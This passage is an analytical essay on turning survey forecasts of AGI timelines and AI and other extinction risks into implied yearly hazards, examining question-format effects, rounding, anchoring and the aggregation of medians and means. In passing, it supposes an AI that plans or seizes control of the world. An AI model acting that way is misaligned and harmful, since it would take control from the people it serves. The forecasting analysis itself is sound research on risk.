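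*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any curve-fitting. The table adds the yearly chance that HLMI arrives, given that it hasn't yet.

| Question form | Median answers | Yearly chance of arrival, first period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 2.1% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
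| Fixed year | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

The two forms of question imply different dates and different patterns in the yearly chance. It keeps rising when people choose years for given probabilities, but rises and then falls by a third when they choose probabilities for given years. One possible reason is that people choose comfortable numbers. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years can write 10%, 30% and 50% without much thought, and someone asked about 90% has to name a year even if they doubt that the event will ever happen.

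Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the effect isn't limited to one group. The XPT and LEAP questions about catastrophe use fixed years. If the same effect applies to them, forecasters asked for the year in which the risk reaches 5% would probably give earlier dates than their answers for 2050 and 2100 imply. But an effect found with probabilities of 10% to 90% may not carry over to probabilities below 1%.

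Describing the event differently changed the forecasts even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are so far apart, though only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

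Combining many people's answers into one curve also affects the curve's shape. Respondents typed in numbers without seeing a curve, and Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and took the mean. Adamczewski found that the type of fitted curve had little effect on the combined result, but that using the median instead of the mean had a large effect. The mean curve for HLMI reaches 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110, so the yearly chance of arrival halves after 2047. Adamczewski's preferred curve reaches 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, and its yearly chance of arrival more than triples, from 0.9% to 3.1%.

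Some of that contrast arises because his curve also merges the questions about tasks and occupations. But on every question he examined, the median curve was more concentrated than the mean. Averaging forecasts that disagree stretches the curve at both ends. The yearly chance then falls in later decades because the early years that some forecasters favoured have passed, even if no single forecaster expected a fall.

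### Extinction with and without a time limit

In the same surveys, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no time limit. For the 2023 survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. That year, AI Impacts also gave some participants a version that specified "within the next 100 years".

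The limit made no difference to the median, which was again 5%. Felton (2024) reports this figure in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, but calls it a mean. But Grace and colleagues found that 47% of people gave at least 10% without the limit, compared with 41% with it. With samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain a six-point gap.

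Taken literally, equal medians imply that AI poses no risk after about 2123. That would make sense if everyone expected a single dangerous transition this century, but not if the danger were permanent.

The respondents' own dates suggest a less literal reading. On the mean curve, HLMI has about an 80% chance of arriving within a hundred years. If all the danger comes with its arrival, the limit should lower a 5% risk to about 4%, and someone who answers in round numbers would still write 5%. If the danger comes with the automation of every occupation, which has about an even chance of happening in that time, the limit should roughly halve the risk. The answers fit the HLMI dates better, but they would also fit if respondents ignored the limit.

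In September 2026 AI Impacts published a further survey, carried out in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that about a tenth of the researchers invited responded and that the analysis used 1,580 researchers' answers. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated had moved to 2098. The median answer to the extinction question with no time limit had risen from 5% to 10%.

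The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the extinction question in each survey, the share of people who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. When most people answer either 5% or 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as that share passes one half.

### From AGI dates to yearly risk

The participant who multiplied a distribution of AGI arrival dates by a chance of disaster was treating AI as a step risk with an uncertain date. Anyone can do the same with published surveys, because several groups have forecast both when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster. The missing number is the delay between AGI's arrival and the disaster, and the result depends heavily on it.

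In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, surveyed the people who were about to attend. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. People who attend such an event already think the danger is serious. Their median date for a 25% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, was 2030, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2033.

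The table is an illustration and does not show the forecast of anyone at the summit. It treats the medians as one person's views, attributes the whole 25% to AI, and counts from the start of 2026. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, passes through both AGI dates and gives a 95% chance of AGI by 2050. Each row assumes something different about what happens after AGI arrives, with the level of danger set so that the total risk by 2100 is 25%.

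| After AGI arrives | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2026–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe at once, or never | 6.3% | 23.7% | 25% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| Catastrophe ten years later, or never | 0% | 20.4% | 25% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.12% |
| Catastrophe thirty years later, or never | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0.58% |
| The same risk every year from then on | 0.2% | 6.5% | 25% | 0.03% | 0.33% | 0.44% |

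With no delay, the yearly risk peaks at about 2.4% around 2031 and is close to zero by mid-century. A ten-year delay moves the peak to the early 2040s. With a thirty-year delay, there is little or no risk until the 2050s, and most of the risk falls in the 2060s. If AGI stays equally dangerous for as long as it exists, the yearly risk rises towards 0.44% and never falls. All four paths fit the summit's two AGI dates and its figure for 2100.

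A fixed delay is unrealistic, since nobody would expect a catastrophe exactly ten years after AGI. Spreading the delay over a range of years would smooth out the zeros in the table but keep the peaks in the same order.

LEAP's eighth wave gives a slower curve. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert also gave a 25% chance that, if this happens, it will be by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047. Multiplying the 80% by the experts' median chance for each date gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100.

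A few weeks later, the same panel's experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a different event from the one forecast at the summit. If there were no delay between AGI and catastrophe, AGI would need a 6.25% chance of ending in catastrophe to produce this total. The chance by 2050 would then be 2.5%, and the yearly risk would be about 0.10% until 2050 and 0.05% afterwards. With a twenty-year delay, the chance by 2050 would be only about 0.5%, and the yearly risk would rise from 0.02% before 2050 to 0.09% afterwards.

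The experts' actual forecast for 2050 was 2%. A five-year delay gives almost exactly that figure if the chance of AGI grows in a straight line between the dates they gave. This is weak evidence for a five-year delay, because 2% and 2.5% are about as close as two rounded answers can get. A five-year delay also implies no risk before 2031, because a catastrophe by 2030 would have required AGI by 2025. Yet the experts gave a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by then, probably because they expected some danger from systems short of AGI.

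The delay can even be negative. The summit's definition covers manual work, and one respondent would have given an AGI date one to three years earlier if the question had been only about computer jobs. A system that could plan a takeover might therefore exist before one that could do all the manual work the definition requires. LEAP's date depends on most of the panel agreeing that AGI has arrived, which could happen well after it does.

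The date a forecaster gives also depends on what counts as the date of the catastrophe. One of the LessWrong participants used the date when it becomes too late to prevent it, not the date when the last person dies. If two forecasters both expected an AI to take control in 2035 and people to die out in 2060, the one using this definition would give 2035 and the one forecasting extinction would give 2060.

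The calculations above also assume that AGI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. At the summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). If early AGI is more dangerous, perhaps because there is less time to prepare, more of the total risk belongs in the years just after 2030 than the table shows.

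## Why forecasts for different dates fail to fit together

Calculating yearly risk from forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 assumes that all three describe one view of the future, but often they don't. The superforecasters' natural disaster forecasts implied a doubling of yearly risk that few of them would defend. The most worried biosecurity experts' forecasts implied a risk that fell and then rose, largely because of one round number. Some oddities like these arise in a single person's answers, and others appear only after combining many people's answers into one figure for each date.

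### Careless answers

Several XPT participants commented online after the tournament. One remembered a lot of low-effort participation, including people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Another said that only about a third of their group joined its discussions. A third, probably on a different team, had seen similarly baffling answers and concluded that the organisers had not selected superforecasters very strictly.

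We can't tell from these recollections how common incoherent answers were. The participant who mentioned them hoped the organisers had filtered them out, but did not know. The published data contain other forecasts that are hard to defend. Of the 157 people who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, five gave exactly zero, all of them superforecasters. Ten of 161 gave zero for nuclear extinction and nine of 159 for natural extinction, although a large enough asteroid could kill everyone. The people who answered zero presumably meant the chance was too small to be worth writing down.

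The workload left participants little time to work out what their answers for the three dates implied together. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, as quoted by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged people to look at more. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the reasoning.

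Participants also had little to gain from tuning their answers. Alexander argues that at such low probabilities, a little extra money or credit isn't worth the effort. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 3% and 0.4%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity reaches 2100, the observer should lower the probability that the first is right only from 50% to about 49%.

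### Neglecting the length of the period

People often respond to what a question is about and ignore the quantity involved, a tendency psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the standard example, people's answers did not depend on whether 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds would die. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman predicted that forecasters would treat time in the same way. When considering whether a government will fall within some period, they would weigh the arguments for and against its fall and ignore the length of the period.

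Barbara Mellers, who ran forecasting tournaments with Philip Tetlock, tested in several studies whether people adjust their forecasts for the length of the period. In one, some forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months, and others estimated the chance for six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

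If the risk were constant, a 40% chance over three months would become 64% over six. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that the monthly risk drops to a thirtieth after three months. Under the same assumption, the superforecasters' 15% would become 28%, so their 24% implies a drop of about 31%. A modest drop might be reasonable, since a government that survives three more months of civil war may be stronger than it looked, but a thirtyfold drop is much harder to explain.

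These answers allow a rough estimate of how the same habit would affect forecasts covering decades. When the period doubled, the superforecasters' cumulative hazard grew by a factor of 1.69 instead of two. If that rule held for periods of 8, 28 and 78 years, a constant yearly risk would appear to fall by 37% after 2030 and by another 24% after 2050. In the tournament, all five groups' yearly hazards for nuclear catastrophe fell by between 17% and 36% after 2050, so a mild neglect of time could explain the whole fall. It doesn't explain the forecasts before 2050, because the superforecasters' nuclear hazard barely changed after 2030, when the rule predicts a fall of more than a third.

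This is a long extrapolation from one question about one government. The formats also differed, since Mellers gave each forecaster one period, while XPT participants gave figures for all three dates. That probably helped the XPT participants, because the difference between 2030 and 2100 is harder to ignore when you see both.

### Choosing very small numbers

When forecasters neglect time, the yearly risk implied by their forecasts falls over time. Time neglect therefore can't explain why the superforecasters' implied yearly risk of nuclear extinction rises tenfold over the century, or why their implied yearly risk of AI extinction rises 120-fold after 2030 alone. Those forecasts start from tiny probabilities, which are hard to estimate well.

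The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, compares such questions with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who has no idea can still rule out twenty billion people and probably anything below ten thousand, which limits how wrong the guess can be. The probability of extinction has no such lower limit. In the tournament's data, the highest superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. The superforecasters also disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100, most clearly on AI.

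With such a wide range to choose from, many people probably just pick an order of magnitude. The medians give some support for this. The tournament collected superforecasters' forecasts of both catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear war, natural disasters and all causes together, giving eight medians for each date. Four of the eight for 2030 are exact powers of ten (0.01% twice, 0.001% and 0.0001%), compared with one for 2050 and one for 2100.

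The table shows what rounding does to invented forecasters who believe in a constant yearly risk.

| True yearly risk | Rounding habit | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002% | Nearest power of ten | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 0.00045% | 0% |
| 0.0005% | Nearest power of ten | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0013% | 0% | 0.0018% |
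| 0.02% | Figures starting with 1 or 5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.013% | 0.020% | 0.010% |
| 0.02% | Figures starting with 1, 2 or 5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.025% | 0.015% | 0.030% |

Rounding forecasts to powers of ten can make the implied yearly risk fall to zero for decades. With the milder rounding habits in the last two rows, the same belief implies a yearly risk that rises and then falls in one case, and falls and then rises in the other. None of these forecasters made a larger error than people routinely make when they round.

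### Anchors and floors

The institute also tested how much question format affects forecasts. In its survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers first showed the same group examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

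According to titotal, the best explanation is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen or thought of pulls their estimate towards it. Odds make people think of lottery tickets, while percentages make them think of figures between 1 and 100. But the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which had more effect. Commenters on the announcement disagreed about this, and one suggested separating the two effects by pairing percentages with very rare events and odds with common ones, such as a coin landing tails.

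An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the designers had not thought much about this effect and that its size surprised them. The employee expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. The public's answers fell by almost six orders of magnitude, so the superforecasters' could fall by three and the employee would still be right.

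A change of format that divided every small probability by a thousand would also divide the yearly risk by a thousand, but its relative rises and falls would stay the same. The format changes the pattern of risk over time only when it affects some dates more than others, for example by creating a floor. titotal imagines Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, estimating the chance that Yellowstone has a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A person who reasons like Ed will give much the same answer for 2030, 2050 and 2100, because the answer comes from ignorance rather than from the length of the period.

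The public's median forecasts for nuclear extinction were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, so they changed little with the date. For AI extinction, the medians were 0.001%, 1% and 2%. The two sets differ only for 2030, where the nuclear figure is a thousand times higher. Taken literally, these medians imply that the yearly risk of nuclear extinction falls to zero from 2031 to 2050, while the yearly risk of AI extinction rises 400-fold.

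Tournament participants may also have anchored on earlier estimates. The background material for the AI question listed seven, four of them exactly 5%, and the AI specialists' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected that many people treated Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by Carlsmith as the highest respectable figures and were reluctant to go above them. The superforecasters saw the same material and gave 0.38%, so either the anchor was weak or they resisted it better.

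An anchor like this can also distort how the forecast risk changes over time, because earlier estimates exist for only some of the dates. Hadshar compares the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI with several earlier ones, all for 2070 or later. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is a constant 0.01% a year, or 0.08% by 2030, 0.28% by 2050 and 0.78% by 2100. If she sees a list of 5% estimates and in response raises only her 2100 figure, to 3%, her yearly risk after 2050 appears to be five and a half times what it was before.

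Errors in the 2030 and 2100 forecasts can together imply a time of perils that the forecaster doesn't believe in. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives a total risk of 0.8% by 2030, 2.8% by 2050 and 7.5% by 2100. Someone who believes the risk is constant at that level might answer 0.5%, 3% and 5%, because they put the 2030 figure a little low and add too little for the years from 2050 to 2100. The implied yearly risk then doubles after 2030 and falls by two thirds after 2050.

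### What medians hide

Organisers usually publish a group's median for each date, and a median can conceal incoherent answers completely.

If every member of a group gives coherent forecasts, the group's median can't fall from one date to a later one. Everyone who gave at least 3% for 2030, for example, must also have given at least 3% for 2050, and the same holds for any other level. The number of people at or above a given level therefore never falls. With an odd number of people, the median is the highest level that more than half of them reach, so it can't fall either. With an even number, the median is the average of the two middle answers, and the same argument shows that neither of those can fall.

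If the same people forecast both dates and their median is lower for the later one, at least one of them gave a lower probability for the later date, which is incoherent. But the median can rise even when most of the forecasters are incoherent. Suppose five forecasters give 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% for 2030 and, in the same order, 6%, 1.5%, 2.5%, 3.5% and 4.5% for 2050. The median rises from 3% to 3.5%, although four of the five gave a lower probability for 2050 than for 2030.

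Medians remain a good way to forecast a single date. On the tournament's short-range questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. But a hazard comes from comparing two medians, and the person in the middle for 2030 may be far from the middle for 2100. In this invented group, all three forecasters are coherent:

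| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 6% | 6.3% | 0.64% | 0.053% | 0.006% |
| Ben | 1% | 3.5% | 9.3% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| Chloe | 0.1% | 5% | 20% | 0.013% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Median of the three | 1% | 5% | 9.3% | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.093% |

Anna expects yearly risk to fall, Ben expects it to stay the same, and Chloe expects it to grow. The medians of their forecasts imply that it peaks between 2031 and 2050, which none of them expects. This happens because the median forecast is Ben's for 2030 and 2100 but Chloe's for 2050.

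It would be better to work out each person's hazards first and then take the median for each period. In this example, that gives Ben's level path. The organisers have published the tournament's individual forecasts, so anyone could do the same with real answers.

### What averages add

The mean has a different problem when forecasters disagree about the level of risk. Suppose half of a group thinks the risk is a constant 0.02% a year and the other half thinks it is a constant 1%.

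| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk half | 0.16% | 0.56% | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| High-risk half | 7.7% | 24% | 54% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 3.9% | 12.5% | 27.9% | 0.50% | 0.47% | 0.39% |

The hazard implied by the mean falls by more than a fifth, though nobody in the group expects it to fall. Survival is evidence against the higher level of risk, as in the invented nuclear example with two possible levels. By the end of 2100, the higher level's weight has dropped from 50% to 32%.

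If one person finds the two views equally likely, this fall is part of her own forecast. But most readers of a group forecast will think the fall means that the forecasters expect the world to become safer, which they don't here.

Using the median doesn't solve the problem for this group, because adding one person can change it greatly. The median for 2100 is 1.5% if that person joins the low-risk half and 54% if they join the high-risk half.

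Real groups disagree at least as much as this. If we convert each participant's forecast of extinction by 2100 into a constant yearly rate and leave out the zeros, the median rate is 0.029% and the mean is 0.165%. The most pessimistic participant's rate was 4% a year, which implies a 96% chance of extinction by 2100. The yearly risk implied by such a group's average forecasts would fall over time, whatever each member thought about how the danger would change.

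### Totals and parts

The superforecasters' forecasts of extinction from individual causes add up to less than half of their 1% forecast for all causes by 2100. Hadshar explains that the organisers asked for the total separately and did not calculate it from the causes. The pathogen forecasts come from a later survey that covered only 2100, so the table leaves them out.

| Superforecasters' medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
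|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all causes | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI, nuclear war and natural disasters added together | 0.0015% | 0.041% | 0.46% |
| Share of the total | 15% | 14% | 46% |
| Catastrophe, all causes | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| AI, nuclear war and natural disasters added together | 0.51% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Share of the total | 60% | 67% | 68% |

For catastrophe, the share hardly changes. Adding the 1.8% for pathogens brings it to 88% for 2100. For extinction, the share is tiny until 2050 and then triples. Pathogens can't fill that gap, since the superforecasters gave them only a 0.012% chance of causing extinction by 2100.

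This affects the almost twelvefold rise in their total extinction hazard after 2030. The total averages 0.0145% a year between 2031 and 2050, but the three named causes together account for only about 0.002%. So almost all of the rise comes from the remainder, which no question covered.

Part of the remainder may come from taking medians. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2050 at 0.001%, 0.03% and 0.5%, and the chance of nuclear extinction, in the same order, at 0.3%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The medians are 0.03% and 0.01%, which add up to 0.04%. But the forecasters' own totals are 0.301%, 0.04% and 0.501%, with a median of about 0.3%. These three medians almost exactly match the superforecasters' figures, even though each forecaster's own estimates are consistent.

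However, the example works only because the person who worries most about nuclear war worries least about AI. In the tournament, forecasters who were pessimistic about one risk tended to be pessimistic about the others. If everyone had the same rank on every question, the same person would give the median forecast each time and the medians would add up exactly. The correlation was not perfect, and extinction forecasts vary so widely that small differences in rank between questions could open a large gap. Still, it seems very unlikely that these differences account for six sevenths of the total.

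### Oddities that may be real beliefs

Some of these patterns, most plausibly the steep rise in the hazard of AI extinction, could reflect what the forecasters actually think. The superforecasters gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2050, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone who thinks that AI would have to reach AGI to kill everyone, and that AGI is decades away, should give an almost negligible chance of AI extinction by 2030. So their views explain why the hazard rises, though not necessarily by how much.

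The fall in the nuclear hazard after 2050 is harder to judge, because neglect of time and uncertainty about the level of risk both produce it. A forecaster who is learning from quiet decades, unlike one who is neglecting time, must give some weight to a much higher risk than her overall forecast suggests, as the invented forecaster did who gave a 10% chance to a yearly risk of 0.6%. Asking forecasters what range of yearly risks they consider possible would therefore distinguish the two explanations, which can't be done from the published medians.

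The superforecasters may have treated total extinction risk as a fresh question and chosen 0.01%, 0.3% and 1% without comparing them with their forecasts for each cause. This seems likelier than the remainder being an allowance for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Such an allowance is sensible, but it should make up a larger share of the total for 2100 than for 2050, since there will have been more time to invent unknown technologies. Instead, the remainder falls from 86% of the superforecasters' total for 2050 to 54% of their total for 2100.

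For the doubtful cases, the organisers could show forecasters the yearly risks their answers imply and ask whether they want to change those answers.

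## Whether forecasts can tell rising, falling and stepwise risk apart

In most of these forecasts, the path of yearly risk depends on one or two numbers that the forecasters could easily have written differently. The table compares the main cases. Where yearly risk rises or falls, the last column gives a forecast that would have made it level if the other dates had stayed the same. Where it is level, the column gives a forecast that would have made it change.

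| Source | Event | Group | Shape implied | What would flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | One author | None, since there is one date | Any shape fits |
| XPT, 2022 | Natural extinction | Superforecasters | Level | 0.0064% by 2100, not 0.0043%, doubles the risk after 2050 |
| XPT | Natural catastrophe | Superforecasters | Nearly doubles after 2030 | 0.0043% by 2030, not 0.0026% |
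| XPT | Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | Level, then falls by a third after 2050 | 5% by 2100, not 4% |
| XPT | Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | Rises tenfold over the century | 0.0076% by 2030 and 0.027% by 2050, not 0.001% and 0.01% |
| XPT | Engineered pandemic | Superforecasters | Doubles, then falls by a fifth | 0.43% by 2030, not 0.25% |
| XPT | Engineered pandemic | Biosecurity experts | More than doubles, then falls sevenfold | 3.9% by 2050, not 8%, removes the fall |
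| XPT | AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | Rises 29-fold, then falls by a fifth | 0.21% by 2030, not 0.01%, removes the rise; 0.62% by 2050, not 0.73%, removes the fall |
| XPT | AI catastrophe | AI experts | Rises fivefold, then falls by a third | 1.5% by 2030, not 0.35%, removes the rise; 3.8% by 2050, not 5%, removes the fall |
| XPT | AI extinction | Superforecasters | Rises throughout | 0.11% by 2050, not 0.03%, removes the second rise |
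| XPT | AI extinction | AI experts | Rises 22-fold, then falls by over a quarter | 0.32% by 2030, not 0.02%, removes the rise; 0.88% by 2050, not 1.1%, removes the fall |
| XPT | Extinction, any cause | Superforecasters | Rises twelvefold, then stays level | 0.086% by 2030, not 0.01% |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI catastrophe, slow progress | Experts | More than doubles, then falls by half | 0.18% by 2030, not 0.08%, removes the rise |
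| LEAP | AI catastrophe, rapid progress | Experts | Level, then halves | 14% by 2100, not 10% |
| LEAP | AI catastrophe, no scenario | Experts | Roughly level | 0.2% by 2030, not 0.3%, doubles the risk after 2030 |

The most common pattern is a rise after 2030, when the yearly risk roughly doubles or more than doubles in ten of the 14 cases that have several dates. It falls after 2050 in eight of them. None of the 14 shows a fall from the start, although forecasts of nuclear catastrophe by three other groups, including the public, fell from the start. Only the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction from any cause show a lasting step up, and almost all of that rise comes from dangers that no question covered.

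Many of the alternative forecasts are very close to the real ones. Few people can tell a probability of 0.2% from one of 0.3%, but if the LEAP experts had given 0.2% for 2030 instead of 0.3%, their forecasts would have implied a yearly risk that doubles instead of one that stays level.

If we ignore changes of about a factor of two or less, as the natural disaster forecasts suggest we should, three remain. AI risk rises after 2030, extinction risk from most man-made causes also rises, and the pandemic risk forecast by biosecurity experts falls after 2050. The rise in extinction risk is the least reliable of the three because it starts from numbers as small as one in a million.

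### What three dates leave open

Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 give the average yearly risk in three periods, but not how the risk changes within each period. For example, the superforecasters' average for AI catastrophe from 2031 to 2050 is consistent with a steady risk of 0.036% a year, or with a 0.72% chance in one year and no risk in the other nineteen. Clancy faced the same problem in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, where he had to choose the year in which pandemic risk jumps.

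If we take the averages at face value, they rule out some paths. A hazard that never falls can't have an average that falls from one period to the next. The superforecasters' average for AI catastrophe drops from 0.036% to 0.028% after 2050, so the hazard they forecast must fall at some point. But the averages don't show when it falls or whether it falls suddenly.

Rising and stepwise paths are harder to separate. Here are three invented paths that fit the superforecasters' forecasts for AI extinction:

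- On the step path, the hazard stays at its tiny 2020s level until late 2046, jumps to 0.0070% a year, and remains there.
- On the climbing path, it grows in a straight line from zero at the start of 2031 and reaches about 0.0105% a year at the end of 2100.
- On the temporary path, it is 0.0015% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.0175% a year from 2051 to 2070, and then the danger ends.

| Path | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | By 2200 |
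|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.03% | 0.17% | 0.38% | 1.1% |
| Climbing | 0.0001% | 0.0076% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.37% | 2.1% |
| Temporary | 0.0001% | 0.015% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% |

The three paths differ by at most a hundredth of a percentage point at every date in the tournament's questions, but by 2200 the risk on the climbing path is more than five times the risk on the temporary one.

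The forecasts don't constrain risk after 2100, and the time of perils hypothesis depends on what happens then. Thorstad's argument about the value of preventing extinction depends on whether the risk eventually drops and how far. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how much the level after the drop matters in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* If humanity still faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, its chance of lasting another million years is about 10⁻⁴³.

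The superforecasters' hazard for extinction from any cause after 2050 is slightly higher than that, at 1.4 in 10,000 a year. If it lasted forever, humanity could expect to survive for about 7,000 more years. If there is a 10% chance that the hazard soon drops to one in a million a year, the expected survival time rises to about 106,000 years, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% chance. As the commenter says, a low probability of very low long-run risk can produce a huge expected value. No forecast for 2100 could confirm or rule out such a 10% chance.

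Even if risk fell before 2100, it could rise again later. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* describes a "Great Filters Hypothesis", in which humanity passes through several periods of unusually high risk. The time of perils is the special case with only one such period. If the biosecurity experts were right that pandemic risk falls after 2050, that could be the end of the only dangerous period or of the first of several.

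### Three models of the next thousand years

In a 2026 study, Sepulveda-Jimenez tested how much the assumed shape matters. He used three kinds of model to estimate the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, a question he calls "deliberately ill-posed".

The simplest model is a time-of-perils model, and the next simplest is a Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the world is always in one of several states and moves between them at given rates, and some of these moves end in collapse. A world that reaches a safe state stops contributing to the risk, so the hazard can change over time even though every rate is constant. The last kind is a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. Both have to be inferred because nobody observes them directly.

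The data barely constrain these models. He treats only the natural background rate as empirically identified, and anchors it to the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's survival so far. For the other rates, he starts from a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data, in which the rates tend to be high or low together. He then updates it on the XPT forecasts of extinction by 2100. The estimate for each group of forecasters also draws on the other groups' forecasts, which moves it part of the way towards theirs.

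The forecasts are about extinction, but the models are about collapse, so a parameter, κ, links the two. After the update, κ has almost the same distribution as before, so the forecasts provide almost no information about it. This is because the same extinction forecast can fit very different chances of collapse. A 1% chance of extinction fits a 2% chance of collapse if half of all collapses end in extinction, or a 10% chance if a tenth do.

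His medians range from about 1% to about 49%, a wider spread than the uncertainty within any one model, and he attributes that spread almost entirely to the choice of model structure. He concludes that a single figure for such a long period mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions and is not a measurement.

We can test the claim with simpler structures. Each row below matches the tournament's median forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 (1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts). The rows differ only in how the risk changes over time.

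| Structure | Risk over 1,000 years, superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Danger ends in 2100, leaving only natural risk | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| The world may become safe in any year, after a century on average | 1.8% | 10% |
| Constant hazard | 12% | 55% |
| Each century adds the first century's hazard again | 51% | 99% |

The superforecasters' column runs from about 1% to about 51%, nearly the same range as in the study, though the structures differ and the match is partly luck. His main claim holds up, but the choice of forecasters also matters, since the experts' figure is two to six times the superforecasters' in every row. Pooling the groups in his study probably hides some of this disagreement, so "almost entirely" may be too strong.

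The ends of his range may also differ in more than structure. He labels the low figure "post-alignment", which presumably describes a world that has already made advanced AI safe. The high figure comes from the causal model without any outside intervention. If so, part of the gap comes from different assumptions about whether people make advanced AI safe, and evidence on that question could narrow it.

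The study uses only the forecasts for 2100. Adding those for 2030 and 2050 would have changed little, because the yearly risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts is about the same after 2050 as it is on average over the whole period. Extending the post-2050 yearly risk gives a 13% risk over 1,000 years, compared with 12% using the average.

### What outcomes can teach

Perhaps we can wait and see whose forecasts come true. For AI catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters gave 0.01% and the AI experts 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the strength of the evidence for the superforecasters is the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave to that outcome:

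likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0035) ≈ 1.003

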